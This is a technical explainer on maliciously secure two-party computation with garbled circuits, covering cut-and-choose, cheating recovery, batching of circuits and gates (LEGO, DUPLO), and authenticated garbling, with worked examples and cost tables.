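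Publishing g^a0, g^a1 and every g^rj commits the garbler to all these labels. To open copy j, the garbler reveals rj, and the evaluator computes the labels itself. For the evaluation copies, the garbler sends the labels for its input and proves in zero knowledge that it used the same exponent, either a0 or a1, in all of them. The saving requires a stronger assumption. The protocol is secure only if nobody can efficiently distinguish g^(a·r) from a random power of g when given g^a and g^r (the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption). The 2007 protocol doesn't depend on any specific assumption of this sort.

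An evaluator can also cheat when it reports the answer to the garbler. To prevent this, Lindell and Pinkas have the garbler include three random numbers, p, a and b, in its input. The circuit computes α = p + answer and β = a·α + b in a finite field, and the evaluator sends both values to the garbler. The garbler checks that β matches α, then subtracts p from α to get the answer. Since p hides the answer, the evaluator learns nothing from α. To change the answer without being caught, it would have to guess the matching β without knowing a or b.

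### What a simulation proof establishes

Each of these repairs blocks a known attack. To rule out unknown attacks as well, cryptographers return to the imaginary arrangement with a trusted third party. For every strategy a cheating party could use in the protocol, they construct a simulator, a program that takes the cheater's place in the imaginary arrangement. The simulator runs the cheater's program and imitates the honest party's side of the protocol, using only what the trusted party would reveal. If no efficient test can distinguish the outcome from that of a real run, the cheater gains nothing from the protocol that it couldn't have gained from the trusted party.

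The outcome includes both what the cheater learns and what the honest party ends up with. Selective failure is therefore a break even if every answer the evaluator accepts is correct. A garbler dealing with a trusted party can refuse to continue, but if it receives no output, it must decide whether to refuse without knowing anything about y. So no simulator can reproduce an evaluator that stops exactly when its first input bit is 0.

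In Lindell and Pinkas's proof for a cheating garbler, the simulator must extract the garbler's input x so that it can give x to the trusted party. The simulator runs the garbler's program until the program opens the check copies, rewinds it to the point before the check copies were drawn, and continues with a new draw. About a quarter of the copies are check copies in the first run and evaluation copies in the second. For these copies, the first run reveals which label stands for which bit, and the second reveals which labels the garbler sends as its input, so the simulator can combine the two to get x.

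The proof of security against a cheating evaluator shows why the parties toss coins jointly to choose which circuits to check. The simulator plays the garbler without knowing x. It reads y from the oblivious transfers and receives the answer z from the trusted party. It builds some correct circuits and some fake ones that output z whatever the input. The evaluator will accept these only if it checks the correct circuits and evaluates the fake ones, so the simulator has to control the coin toss.

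In the joint toss, the evaluator opens its committed string first. Once the simulator sees that string, it can rewind the evaluator's program to the point before the simulator made its own commitment, then commit to a string that produces the draw it wants. A real garbler cannot rewind the evaluator, so the draw in a real run stays random. If the evaluator picked the check copies alone, the simulator could not influence the draw and the proof would fail. Lindell and Pinkas describe no attack on a protocol without the joint toss, and as far as they knew, nobody had noticed the problem before. Their 2011 protocol works without the toss because the evaluator enters its choice in the cut-and-choose oblivious transfer, where the simulator can read it before building the circuits.

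Lindell and Pinkas judged that the two 2006 protocols without full proofs would need considerable changes before they could be proved secure by simulation. The selective-failure attack on Mohassel and Franklin's protocol supports this judgment. Kiraz and Schoenmakers' protocol already included measures against such attacks, and Lindell and Pinkas report no attack on it, only the lack of a full proof.

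A simulation proof is harder to obtain than separate proofs that the protocol keeps inputs private and gives correct answers. But it lets designers build the protocol into a larger one, because general theorems allow them to treat the protocol as a trusted party when they analyse the whole.

### Cheating recovery

Lindell's 2013 protocol needs only one good evaluation copy. If the evaluator's copies disagree, the evaluator can learn the garbler's input x through a second, much smaller computation.

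1. The garbler builds 40 copies. Unlike all other labels, the two labels for each output wire are the same in every copy. The garbler publishes a hash of each, so the evaluator can tell which bit an output label stands for but cannot compute a label it hasn't received.
2. The evaluator tosses a coin for each copy to decide whether to check or evaluate it, and enters these choices and its input in a cut-and-choose oblivious transfer. For each copy it will evaluate, it also receives a random check value.
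3. After receiving the circuits, the evaluator announces its choices. It returns the check values to prove that it didn't take both labels in the copies it calls evaluation copies.
4. The garbler sends the labels for x, and the evaluator runs the evaluation copies. If two of them disagree on some output bit, the evaluator now holds both labels for that wire.
5. The parties run the second computation, using the older majority rule and about 120 copies of a small circuit. The garbler enters x. The evaluator enters the two conflicting labels if it has them, and random values otherwise. If the labels are genuine, the evaluator receives x, and if not it receives nothing.
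6. The garbler opens the check copies of the main circuit and proves that it used the same x in both computations.
7. The evaluator outputs the result on which its copies agreed or, if they disagreed, computes f(x, y) from the recovered x. It gives no sign of which it did.

Honest copies all give the same output, so evaluating them never reveals both labels of an output wire. Two conflicting labels therefore prove that the garbler cheated. To extract x from an honest garbler, the evaluator would have to invert the hash. The check copies can't be opened until step 6 because opening them reveals both output labels, and an evaluator who had both earlier could pass them off as proof of cheating.

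The evaluator has to keep silent about whether it recovered x, for the same reason as under the majority rule. A garbler can still build one copy that outputs garbage only when the first bit of y is 0, so whether the evaluator needs to recover x can depend on y. The proof in step 6 also protects this secret. Without it, the garbler could enter x in the main computation and a different x′ in the second, and if it later saw the answer, it might learn which one the evaluator had used.

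Lindell also deals with the case where the evaluator gets no valid label for some output wire. The evaluator still goes through the second computation, using random values, and stops only when it inspects the check copies. The garbler then can't tell whether the evaluator stopped because of a bad check copy or because the evaluation failed.

The second computation adds little work. A straightforward circuit for comparing the labels would have more than 20,000 gates for a 128-bit output. Lindell shrinks this circuit by giving the two labels of every output wire the same XOR difference, so the evaluator only has to show that it knows this difference. The oblivious transfers can do the comparison, leaving the circuit with one AND gate for each bit of x.

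For AES, Lindell counts 3.7 million encryptions, compared with 11 million for the 2011 protocol, and less than 40% of that protocol's traffic. Exponentiations, which are slow operations on large numbers, increase by more than a third. By his estimate, recovery saves work whenever the main circuit has more than 1.5 gates per bit of the garbler's input, or 192 gates for a 128-bit input.

### Two other protocols that need only one good copy

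In the same year, Huang, Katz and Evans reached almost the same error bound in *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose* by giving each party both roles. Each party garbles a set of copies, opens half of the other's and evaluates the rest. A party accepts an output bit only if at least one copy from each side gives that bit. An honest party's own copies all give the correct answer, so the other party cannot get a wrong bit accepted.

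To apply this rule, each party has to find out what the other obtained from its circuits. For each output wire, each party chooses one secret number for 0 and one for 1, and splits each secret into one share per copy. The shares serve as the output labels. Recovering a secret takes one more than half of its shares. Opening half the copies reveals half the shares of each secret, and evaluating a good copy supplies the missing share for the correct bit. The parties then use a secure equality test to compare the secrets they hold for each bit, and accept the bit for which the secrets match.

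For an error of 2^-40, each party must garble 44 copies, 88 in total. Huang and colleagues argue that the protocol still takes about a third of the wall-clock time of earlier ones, because both parties work at the same time. Both also receive the output without extra work. However, Brandão notes that if they are supposed to receive different outputs, each circuit may have to compute both, which can double its size.

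Brandão's own protocol recovers the garbler's input as Lindell's does, but without a second computation. The garbler multiplies two secret primes to get a number N, and encrypts its input so that anyone who knows the primes can decrypt it. For each output wire, it also gives the evaluator a square modulo N, with one square root standing for 0 and another for 1. Each evaluation copy gives the evaluator the root for the bit that the copy outputs. If two copies disagree on a bit, the evaluator gets both roots and can use them to factor N and decrypt the garbler's input.

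A small example with N = 21 shows why. Both 5² = 25 and 2² = 4 leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 21, so 5 and 2 are square roots of the same number modulo 21. Their difference, 3, is a factor of 21. In general, the evaluator finds a factor by computing the greatest common divisor of N and the difference between the roots.

Brandão calls this method "forge-and-lose" because a garbler who successfully forges an output loses the privacy of its input. The evaluator does the recovery without any further messages. If the protocol is part of a larger one, the evaluator still has to hide whether it used the recovery.

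Brandão estimates that, with 41 copies of which the evaluator runs at most 20, the commitments and proofs add 55% to the traffic of the garbled circuits for AES. They add only 8% for the hash function SHA-256, whose circuit has 13 times as many gates but only twice as many input and output bits. If the garbler sends seeds in place of the check copies, the circuit traffic shrinks and the same additions rise to 158% and 23% of it. The parties can also reuse the commitments in a later computation to prove that its inputs match earlier inputs or outputs.

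| Protocol | Copies for an error of about 2^-40 | Extra work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindell | 40 | Second computation with about 120 copies of a small circuit | Decisional Diffie-Hellman |
| Huang and colleagues | 44 from each party | Secret sharing and an equality test for each output bit | Computational Diffie-Hellman, with an idealised hash function |
| Brandão | 41 | Commitments for each input and output bit, with 3,072-bit numbers | Hardness of recognising squares modulo N |

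In all three protocols, the extra work depends on the number of input and output bits, not on the number of gates. For large circuits, the number of copies therefore matters most, which favours Lindell's and Brandão's protocols if total work is the concern. Brandão's protocol needs fewer exponentiations than Lindell's, but each takes longer because the numbers are larger. Brandão left a closer comparison to future work.

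### Proofs and running code

A simulation proof applies to a protocol as written, under stated assumptions. Lindell's theorem, for example, assumes that the garbling scheme is secure, and cut-and-choose offers no protection if the scheme is insecure. Tate and Xu, in *On Garbled Circuits and Constant Round Secure Function Evaluation*, found a flaw in a published form of garbled circuit that let even a semi-honest party learn private data wherever several gates shared an input wire. An evaluator who opened every copy of such a circuit would find nothing wrong, because each copy would match its specification.

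Programmers also rarely implement exactly the protocol that the proof covers. Huang and colleagues proved the plain version of their protocol secure, but their Java program used a series of optimisations, one of which replaced the secure equality test with a simple exchange of commitments. They state that the proof can be adapted to each optimisation and leave this to the reader. Lindell and Pinkas treat oblivious transfer as a trusted party, relying on a theorem that covers transfers run one after another. A program that runs the transfers in parallel to save time needs a transfer protocol that is secure in parallel use.

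Ordinary testing is poor at finding mistakes that let a garbler cheat. A program that didn't compare the transferred labels with the commitments would give the right answer in every test between honest parties, because honest parties would never fail that check. Testers would have to write a cheating garbler for each attack, and could cover only the attacks they knew about.

These proofs also model the messages but not the time between them. An evaluator who recovers x has to compute f(x, y) again, and a garbler who can see when the answer arrives may notice the delay. The garbler would then know that the copies had disagreed, which the evaluator's silence is meant to hide. An implementation can avoid this by doing the extra computation in every run, using a dummy value when there is no x to recover.

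## Sharing one round of checks among many computations or gates

Limiting a cheater's chance of success to 2^-40 requires at least 40 copies for a single computation. Two parties who compute the same function many times can use far fewer copies per computation if they check the copies for all the computations together. In *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings*, Lindell and Riva reduced the number to about seven per computation for a thousand computations and about four for a million.

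### Dealing copies into buckets

Suppose the parties plan N computations of the same function.

1. The garbler makes M copies of the circuit and commits to them.
2. The evaluator opens a random selection of them and stops if any is bad. NB copies remain closed.
3. The evaluator deals these at random into N buckets of B copies each.
4. Each computation uses one bucket. The evaluator runs all B copies in it and, thanks to cheating recovery, gets the right answer if at least one is good.

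To cheat, the garbler needs a bucket in which every copy is bad, but it must commit to the copies before the evaluator randomly assigns them to buckets. A few bad copies will probably escape inspection, but they are very unlikely to fill a bucket. Making many bad copies raises that chance, but the evaluator will then almost certainly open one during inspection.

If the garbler falsifies t copies, its chance of success is at most

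[C(M − t, NB − t) / C(M, NB)] × N × [C(t, B) / C(NB, B)].

The first fraction is the probability that the evaluator opens none of the bad copies. The last fraction is the probability that a particular bucket then contains only bad copies, and the factor N accounts for all the buckets.

The table applies this formula to 1,024 computations with buckets of six. The garbler makes 7,229 copies, and the evaluator opens 1,085 (15%) of them.

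| Bad copies | Chance that none is opened | Chance that they then fill a bucket | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 2.7 | 2^-56.0 | 2^-57.4 |
| 20 | 1 in 26 | 2^-40.8 | 2^-45.5 |
| 40 | 1 in 680 | 2^-34.1 | 2^-43.6 |
| 100 | 1 in 13 million | 2^-25.9 | 2^-49.5 |

The garbler does best with about 40 bad copies, which give it about a 1 in 13 trillion chance of corrupting at least one of the 1,024 computations. If the parties instead ran 1,024 separate computations with 40 copies each, the garbler would have 1,024 chances to cheat, and the total risk would rise to about 2^-30. Keeping the total at 2^-40 would take 50 copies per computation, compared with 7.06 in the batch.

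### How large the buckets must be

Lindell and Riva prove that if the evaluator opens half the copies, the garbler's chance is at most 2^-s as long as

B ≥ s/(1 + log N) + 1,

where the logarithm is to base 2. In outline, the bound follows from the formula above.

1. When the evaluator opens half the copies, all t bad ones stay closed with probability at most 2^-t. The garbler's chance is therefore at most N × 2^-t × C(t, B) / C(NB, B).
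2. The product 2^-t × C(t, B) is the probability of getting exactly B heads in t tosses of a fair coin, which is never more than 1/2. Whatever t the garbler picks, its chance is at most N / (2 × C(NB, B)).
3. With three or more buckets, C(NB, B) is at least N^B × 2^(B−2). The garbler's chance is therefore at most 1/(2N)^(B−1), which is no more than 2^-s when (B − 1)(1 + log N) ≥ s.

Adding one copy to every bucket divides the bound by 2N, whereas adding a copy to a computation checked on its own halves the garbler's chance. For 512 computations and s = 40, the condition gives buckets of five, so the garbler makes ten copies per computation. For 524,288 computations and the same s, it gives buckets of three, so the garbler makes six copies per computation.

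Opening half the copies is usually wasteful, because the random dealing already provides much of the protection. Lindell and Riva list these options for an error of 2^-40:

| Computations | Share of copies opened | Bucket size | Copies made | Copies per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% | 4 | 40,960 | 40.00 |
| 1,024 | 35% | 5 | 7,877 | 7.69 |
| 1,024 | 15% | 6 | 7,229 | 7.06 |
| 1,048,576 | 35% | 3 | 4,839,582 | 4.62 |
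| 1,048,576 | 2% | 4 | 4,279,903 | 4.08 |

The parties can make and check the copies before they know their inputs. Once they have the inputs, the evaluator only runs one bucket, so the bucket size largely determines how long they wait for an answer. Opening more copies in advance allows smaller buckets but increases the total number of copies. With 1,024 computations, reducing the bucket size from six copies to five increases the total by only 9%, but reducing it from five to four multiplies the total by five.

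Small batches help less. Ten computations need 20 copies each, and 32 computations need 12.5 each if the parties calculate the bound exactly.

### Adapting the protocol to batches

Lindell's cheating recovery doesn't work unchanged in a batch, because it relies on every copy having the same output labels. Honest computations on different inputs give different outputs, so the evaluator would soon hold both labels of some output wire and could extract an honest garbler's input.

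Lindell and Riva therefore give every copy its own output labels. The garbler picks a secret string D for each bucket and a random string R for each output wire. In every copy in the bucket, it encrypts R under the label for 0 and R XOR D under the label for 1. If two copies give different values for the same output wire, the evaluator can decrypt both strings and XOR them to get D, which serves as proof of cheating. The parties can also batch the small circuits used for recovery. Each bucket of these circuits still needs a good majority, but for 1,024 computations, batching reduces the number of recovery circuits from about 125 to 20 per computation.

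Preparing circuits in advance also complicates the security proof, because the usual proofs for garbled circuits assume that the evaluator chooses its input before it sees the circuit. Lindell and Riva offer two solutions. The garbler can commit to the evaluation copies and send them only once the inputs are known, but then the parties have to wait for several circuits to be sent before they get the answer. Or the garbler can send everything in advance, but then the proof only works if the hash function is treated as ideal.

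Huang, Katz and colleagues developed the same idea independently in *Amortizing Garbled Circuits* (2014). Their evaluator always opens half the copies, so they need somewhat more copies per computation: 32 for a batch of two computations, 20 for seven, 12 for a hundred and 8 for 3,500. Even a batch of two saves a fifth of the copies. Lindell and Riva believe that their own analysis would carry over directly to Huang and colleagues' protocol.

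### Checking gates instead of circuits

Even the circuit for a single computation contains thousands or millions of gates of only a few types, so many of them are identical. *LEGO for Two-Party Secure Computation* (Nielsen and Orlandi, 2009) used this repetition five years before the work on batches of circuits. The garbler makes many separate garbled NAND gates, since any circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. The evaluator tests a random selection and deals the rest into buckets, one for each gate of the circuit. It then joins the buckets into a circuit that works despite a few bad gates.

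The number of buckets, N, is now the number of gates in the circuit, so larger circuits need smaller buckets. If one good gate per bucket were enough and the evaluator recognised every bad gate it opened, the condition above would require four gates per bucket for AES, which has 6,800 gates, and three for a circuit of a billion gates.

The evaluator also runs only one circuit, although each gate in it consists of several garbled gates. The protocol therefore doesn't need a mechanism to make the parties use the same input in many copies.

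### Soldering

Gates made separately have unrelated labels, so the output label of one gate can't be used as an input label for the next. The parties connect the gates in a step called soldering. In later versions of LEGO, the label for 1 on every wire is the label for 0 XORed with the same secret string Δ.

Suppose an output wire has labels O0 and O1, and the parties want to connect it to an input wire with labels L0 and L1. The garbler reveals S = O0 XOR L0. An evaluator holding O0 computes O0 XOR S = L0, and one holding O1 computes O1 XOR S = L0 XOR Δ = L1. S converts either label, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which bit its label stands for.

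A malicious garbler could reveal S XOR Δ instead, which would flip the bit. To prevent this, the garbler commits in advance to the label for 0 on every wire, using commitments that can be combined. The evaluator computes a commitment to O0 XOR L0 from the commitments to O0 and L0. The garbler can open the combined commitment without revealing either label, but cannot open it to a false value.

Soldering can require more traffic than the garbled gates. In a bucket of five, the garbler connects the two inputs and the output of four gates to those of the fifth, which takes 12 strings. Connecting the bucket's inputs to the rest of the circuit takes two more. At 128 bits each, these 14 strings come to 1,792 bits, while the five garbled gates take 1,280 bits at 256 bits each. The commitments add to this traffic.

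The commitments in the 2009 protocol required slow public-key operations for every gate. *Constant Round Maliciously Secure 2PC with Function-independent Preprocessing using LEGO* (Nielsen, Schneider and Trifiletti, 2017) presented the first implementation of a LEGO protocol, using a newer scheme in which making or opening a commitment takes less than a microsecond on average. According to the paper, most researchers had believed until then that LEGO was impractical because it needed commitments on every wire.

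Soldering is still the main disadvantage of checking gates. LEGO has to process every gate's wires, while a protocol that checks whole circuits needs special measures only for the input and output wires. Kolesnikov, Nielsen and colleagues conclude in *DUPLO* (2017) that LEGO is faster only for large circuits, where garbling fewer gates makes up for the soldering.

Sharing Δ among all gates also makes the test weaker. If the evaluator saw both labels of any wire, it could compute Δ and decrypt the rest of the circuit. It can therefore test each gate on only one of the four possible input pairs, so it may detect a gate with a single wrong row only a quarter of the time. LEGO protocols have to use larger buckets or test more gates to make up for this.

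### From a good majority to one good gate

The number of good gates a bucket needs depends on whether the evaluator can recognise a valid label. In a simplified version of LEGO from 2013, the evaluator cannot, so it runs all the gates in a bucket and takes the majority output. The garbler then needs three bad gates to defeat a bucket of five. If one good gate were enough, the garbler would also need three bad gates to defeat a bucket of three.

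The original protocol already needed only one good gate per bucket, because it attached filters to the wires. A filter contains hashes of the wire's two labels in random order. The evaluator hashes the label it has obtained and accepts it if the result matches either hash, which doesn't reveal the bit. However, most of the filters on each wire have to be good. A bad filter could accept the label for 0 and reject the label for 1, so the evaluator would fail only if the wire carried a 1. Filters add little overhead compared with large garbled components, and Kolesnikov and colleagues returned to this arrangement in DUPLO.

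A bucket with one good gate always produces the correct label, but a bad gate in the same bucket may produce the other valid label. The evaluator then holds both labels of a wire, and their XOR is Δ. In Nielsen and colleagues' protocol, Δ lets the evaluator recover the garbler's input and compute f on its own.

This achieves cheating recovery without a second computation. Huang and colleagues had pointed out that Lindell's version would not work well for gates, because the proof of cheating could come from any gate and the recovery circuit would have to be at least as large as the original.

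Kolesnikov and colleagues also describe a later protocol that needs one good gate per bucket and no majority of filters. It replaces the commitments with a special kind of hash that lets the evaluator verify labels by itself. It also detects a bad gate half the time instead of a quarter of the time, but at the time it required more traffic overall than the best version with commitments.

### Components of intermediate size

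In DUPLO, Kolesnikov and colleagues let the parties choose the size of the components they check, from single gates to whole circuits. Smaller components allow smaller buckets because there are more of them, but they leave more wires to solder, since only the wires inside a component are already connected.

Adding more components eventually stops helping. Each bucket must contain at least two copies, since a single bad copy would fill a bucket of one. Kolesnikov and colleagues find little improvement beyond a few million components. Once a computation is large enough to be split into that many, the parties should make the components larger to reduce soldering.

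DUPLO gives each component its own Δ so that large components can be checked. The evaluator can then open a component completely and detect every fault in it without compromising the others. However, to solder two components, the garbler must also reveal the XOR of their Δs.

Kolesnikov and colleagues tested different component sizes on the product of two 16 × 16 matrices of 32-bit numbers. They split the matrices into square blocks and used one component to multiply two blocks and another to add two blocks. The table gives the running time per product in seconds.

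| Block size | Multiplications per product | AND gates in each | 1 product | 32 products | 128 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 512 | 8,192 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 65,536 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 524,288 | 52.3 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 4,194,304 | 351.0 | 11.3 | 9.3 |

For one matrix product, using small blocks is 31 times faster than using the whole circuit as a single component, which leaves nothing to batch. With 32 or 128 products, there are enough components to batch even at larger block sizes, and 4 × 4 blocks are fastest. Even the smallest blocks avoid most of the soldering needed to connect individual gates, because a 2 × 2 multiplication has 384 input and output wires, while its 8,192 AND gates have 24,576 in total.

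Splitting AES into its internal steps, by contrast, made it slower, even with 128 encryptions at once. Each encryption took 32 to 35 milliseconds, compared with 28 for the whole circuit. About 40% of the circuit consists of parts that occur only once per encryption, and preparing each additional type of component takes extra work. For a longer computation that calls AES sixteen times, however, using one AES circuit as the component made a single run about five times faster than checking the whole computation as one circuit.

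### A number of circuits independent of the security level

In all these protocols, a higher security level s requires larger buckets or more checks. *Cross&Clean* (Nielsen and Orlandi, 2016) showed that the number of garbled circuits per computation can stay constant regardless of s. Its protocol uses no buckets, allows some computations to go wrong, and repairs them afterwards.

1. The parties exchange their inputs for all N computations in encrypted form, which fixes the inputs.
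2. Each party garbles 1.25N circuits and opens N/4 of the other's. Each bad circuit stays closed with probability at most 0.8, so except with probability 2^-40, at most 124 bad ones remain.
3. Each party runs the other's remaining circuits, one per computation. An honest party may get a wrong answer or none in up to 124 of them.
4. Each party can have a limited number of computations repeated with a slower secure protocol, without revealing which ones.
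5. A final secure computation compares the two lists of answers. If they differ, it repeats the first computation on which they disagree to find out who cheated. It then secretly gives the honest party the cheater's key, with which the honest party can decrypt all the inputs and compute the answers itself.

Together, the parties make 2.5 circuits per computation. A higher s increases only the number of repeats, which doesn't depend on N. Nielsen and Orlandi estimate that very large batches take 2.5 to 2.8 times as many encryption operations as the semi-honest protocol.

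The result is theoretical, and the protocol is not optimized for speed. It also assumes large circuits and at least as many computations as the circuit has gates. In smaller batches, the repeats would make up most of the work. If each party had 124 computations repeated with Lindell's 40-copy protocol, the repeats would take 9,920 circuits. Over 1,024 computations, that is almost ten circuits per computation, already more than Lindell and Riva need in total for each one.

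### What the parties must know in advance

Batching whole circuits works only if the same two parties will compute the same function many times and can estimate how often. Huang and colleagues expect this to be common because businesses usually offer customers a small set of standard transactions. Some larger protocols also repeat one small computation at every step.

Gates and other small components are more flexible. In Nielsen and colleagues' protocol, the parties can make, check and bucket gates before they choose a function, solder the gates together once they know it, and supply their inputs after that. DUPLO allows the same if the parties agree on a set of standard components, such as the instructions of a simple processor.

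Preparing in advance also takes storage. If the garbler sends the evaluation copies early, the evaluator has to keep them until it needs them. At 6,800 gates and 256 bits per gate, the buckets take up about 1.3 gigabytes for 1,024 AES encryptions and more than 900 gigabytes for a million encryptions with buckets of four.

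## Authenticated garbling: checking one circuit gate by gate

Batching helps only when the parties have many computations or gates to check together, and even then they garble several copies of each. *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation* (Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, 2017) uses one garbled circuit, even for a single computation. The evaluator checks each gate as it decrypts it. If a check fails, the evaluator can stop, because the failure doesn't depend on its input. This works because the two parties garble the circuit jointly, so that neither knows what the wire labels stand for.

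### Authenticated bits

An authenticated bit is a secret bit that its holder cannot change without being caught. One party holds the bit b and a string M, the tag. The other party holds two random strings, K and Δ. The strings satisfy

M = K XOR bΔ,

so the tag equals K if b is 0, and K XOR Δ if b is 1.

Suppose the strings have four bits, with Δ = 1011 and K = 0110. If b = 1, the tag is 0110 XOR 1011 = 1101. To reveal the bit, the holder sends 1 and 1101, and the other party recomputes the tag and compares. To pass the bit off as 0, the holder would have to send 0 with the tag 0110. That string is its own tag XOR Δ, so finding it means finding Δ. The holder can't work out Δ from its tag, because 1101 fits every possible Δ, each with a different K. It can only guess, with a 1 in 16 chance of success. With 40-bit strings the chance is 2^-40, and the other party detects a wrong guess.

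Each bit has its own K, but all of one party's bits share the same Δ, so the parties can XOR authenticated bits without exchanging any messages. For example, a second bit, also 1, might have K = 0011 and tag 1000. The XOR of the two bits is 0. The XOR of their tags and the XOR of their keys are both 0101, as the equation requires for a 0. The parties can't compute AND this way, so they have to prepare authenticated products in advance.

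The parties can also authenticate a bit λ that neither of them knows. They split it into two random shares with λ = r XOR s. The garbler holds r and its tag, the evaluator holds s and its tag, and each holds the key for the other's share. The evaluator checks the garbler's shares with a secret string ΔE, and the garbler checks the evaluator's with another, ΔG.

### Garbling the circuit jointly

Every wire has a random mask λ, and the evaluator sees only the masked value, which is the true bit XOR λ. Ordinary garbled circuits also have these masks, which are the random bits that point the evaluator to the right row. The garbler chooses them in that case, but in authenticated garbling the parties secret-share them.

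Take an AND gate with input wires a and b and output wire c. If the masked inputs are u and v, the true inputs are u XOR λa and v XOR λb. Writing · for AND, the correct masked output is

(u XOR λa)·(v XOR λb) XOR λc = u·v XOR u·λb XOR v·λa XOR λa·λb XOR λc.

In each row, u and v are known constants, so the only product of two secrets is λa·λb. Once the parties hold authenticated shares of the three masks and of this product, each can compute its share of the output for all four rows on its own.

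The table shows a gate with λa = 1, λb = 0 and λc = 1. Neither party can see the three middle columns.

| Masked inputs | True inputs | True output | Masked output | Garbler's share r | Evaluator's share s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The whole protocol runs as follows.

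1. In a preprocessing phase, the parties create authenticated shares of the random masks and of one product for each AND gate.
2. Each party computes its shares for the four rows of every AND gate.
3. The garbler encrypts each row under the two input labels and sends it. The row contains the garbler's share r, the tag on r, and the garbler's part of the output label.
4. For each of the evaluator's input bits, the garbler reveals its share of the mask, with the tag. The evaluator works out the mask and announces its masked bit, and the garbler sends the label for it. For the garbler's own input bits, the evaluator reveals its shares, and the garbler sends the masked bits and their labels.
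5. At each AND gate, the evaluator decrypts one row and checks the tag on r. It XORs r with its own share to get the masked output, and assembles the output label.
6. For the output wires, the garbler reveals its shares of the masks, again with tags, and the evaluator unmasks the answer.

Step 3 poses a problem because the right output label depends on the masked output z, which the garbler doesn't know. Wang and colleagues solve it by making ΔG, which the garbler already uses to check the evaluator's bits, the XOR difference between the two labels of every wire. If C0 is the label for masked value 0, the label for z is C0 XOR zΔG. Since z = r XOR s, this equals C0 XOR rΔG XOR sΔG. The garbler knows the first two terms. By the equation for authenticated bits, the third is the XOR of K, the garbler's key for s, and the evaluator's tag on s. The garbler therefore puts C0 XOR rΔG XOR K in the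 row, and the evaluator XORs its tag into the result to get the label for z.

XOR gates need no encrypted rows. The evaluator XORs the two masked inputs together and, separately, the two labels. The output wire's mask is the XOR of the input masks.

The proof that a cheating garbler cannot change the answer is by induction on the gates of the circuit. If the evaluator has the correct masked values on both inputs of a gate, it either gets the correct masked output or rejects the tag, unless the garbler has guessed ΔE. The evaluator therefore outputs the right answer or stops, except with probability 2^-s. The garbler also cannot use different inputs in different copies, because there is only one copy. The simulator in the proof is simpler than Lindell and Pinkas's. It simulates the preprocessing and so has all the masks, which let it compute the garbler's input from the masked bits in step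 4 without rewinding.

### Why stopping reveals nothing

Suppose the garbler corrupts only the first row of the gate in the table, and the evaluator stops at that gate. The garbler then knows that both masked inputs were 0. In an ordinary garbled circuit, it would also know the masks, 1 and 0, and could conclude that the true inputs were 1 and 0, which is a selective-failure attack. In the joint circuit, the garbler has only one share of each mask. The evaluator's shares are random, so to the garbler all four pairs of true inputs remain as likely as they were before.

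The evaluator is also equally likely to stop for every input. A random mask makes the masked value on a wire 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the true bit is. If the two wires have independent masks, the evaluator reaches the corrupted row a quarter of the time for every possible input. *Authenticated Garbling*, a set of lecture notes (Heath, 2025), concludes that corrupting a row is not an attack, since a simulator can reproduce the evaluator's reaction by flipping a coin. Wang and colleagues prove the same point by replacing the evaluator's real input with zeros and showing that the probability of stopping stays the same.

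The garbler can also put a wrong label part in a row, since label parts carry no tags. The evaluator then can't decrypt the next gate properly, and the check there fails. Here too, the row the evaluator uses depends only on masked values, so the garbler learns nothing from this.

With majority output or cheating recovery, the evaluator has to hide any disagreement between its copies, but with authenticated garbling it can stop and say why. It also doesn't need to encode its input in extra random bits to guard against bad labels. The garbler's decision to withhold a label in step 4 can depend only on a masked bit that the garbler has already seen.

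### Preparing the products

All of this depends on the preprocessing, where either party may cheat. Authenticated bits are the easier part, because the equation M = K XOR bΔ describes an oblivious transfer. The party with the keys enters the two strings K and K XOR Δ, and the other party uses b to choose one. Wang and colleagues produce these transfers in bulk with a fast method that sends 168 bits per authenticated bit, for 128-bit labels and s = 40.

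For a product, the parties need authenticated shares of x, y and z with z = x·y. The garbler holds the shares x1, y1 and z1, and the evaluator holds x2, y2 and z2. The product expands to

x1·y1 XOR x1·y2 XOR x2·y1 XOR x2·y2.

Each party can compute one term alone, but the two mixed terms need both parties. To share x1·y2, the evaluator picks a random bit t and sends the garbler two encrypted bits. It encrypts t with a hash of K, its key for x1, and t XOR y2 with a hash of K XOR ΔE. The garbler's tag on x1 is either K or K XOR ΔE, so the garbler can decrypt only one bit, which is t XOR x1·y2. That bit is the garbler's share of the term, and t is the evaluator's.

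A cheating party can enter a false y-bit in this exchange, so the parties check every product. The correct z is 0 if x is 0 and y if x is 1. Neither party knows x, so each computes hashes of tags and keys for both cases and encrypts them so that the other party can decrypt only the one that matches that other party's share of x. A secure equality test then tells both parties whether their results agree.

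The check guarantees that the product is correct, but a cheater can tamper with it so that it passes for only one value of the other party's share of x. If the check passes, the cheater learns that share. If it fails, which happens half the time, the other party stops. A cheater who tries this on t products passes every check with probability 2^-t, so they can learn something about a few products but almost certainly not about more than 40.

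To remove these leaks, the parties combine several products into one. Take two products, (x′, y′, z′) and (x″, y″, z″). The parties reveal d = y′ XOR y″ and set

x = x′ XOR x″, y = y′, z = z′ XOR z″ XOR d·x″.

The new z is correct because x·y′ = x′·y′ XOR x″·y′ and y′ = y″ XOR d. A cheater who knows the other party's share of x′ but not of x″ still doesn't know that party's share of x, so one leak-free product is enough to protect the result.

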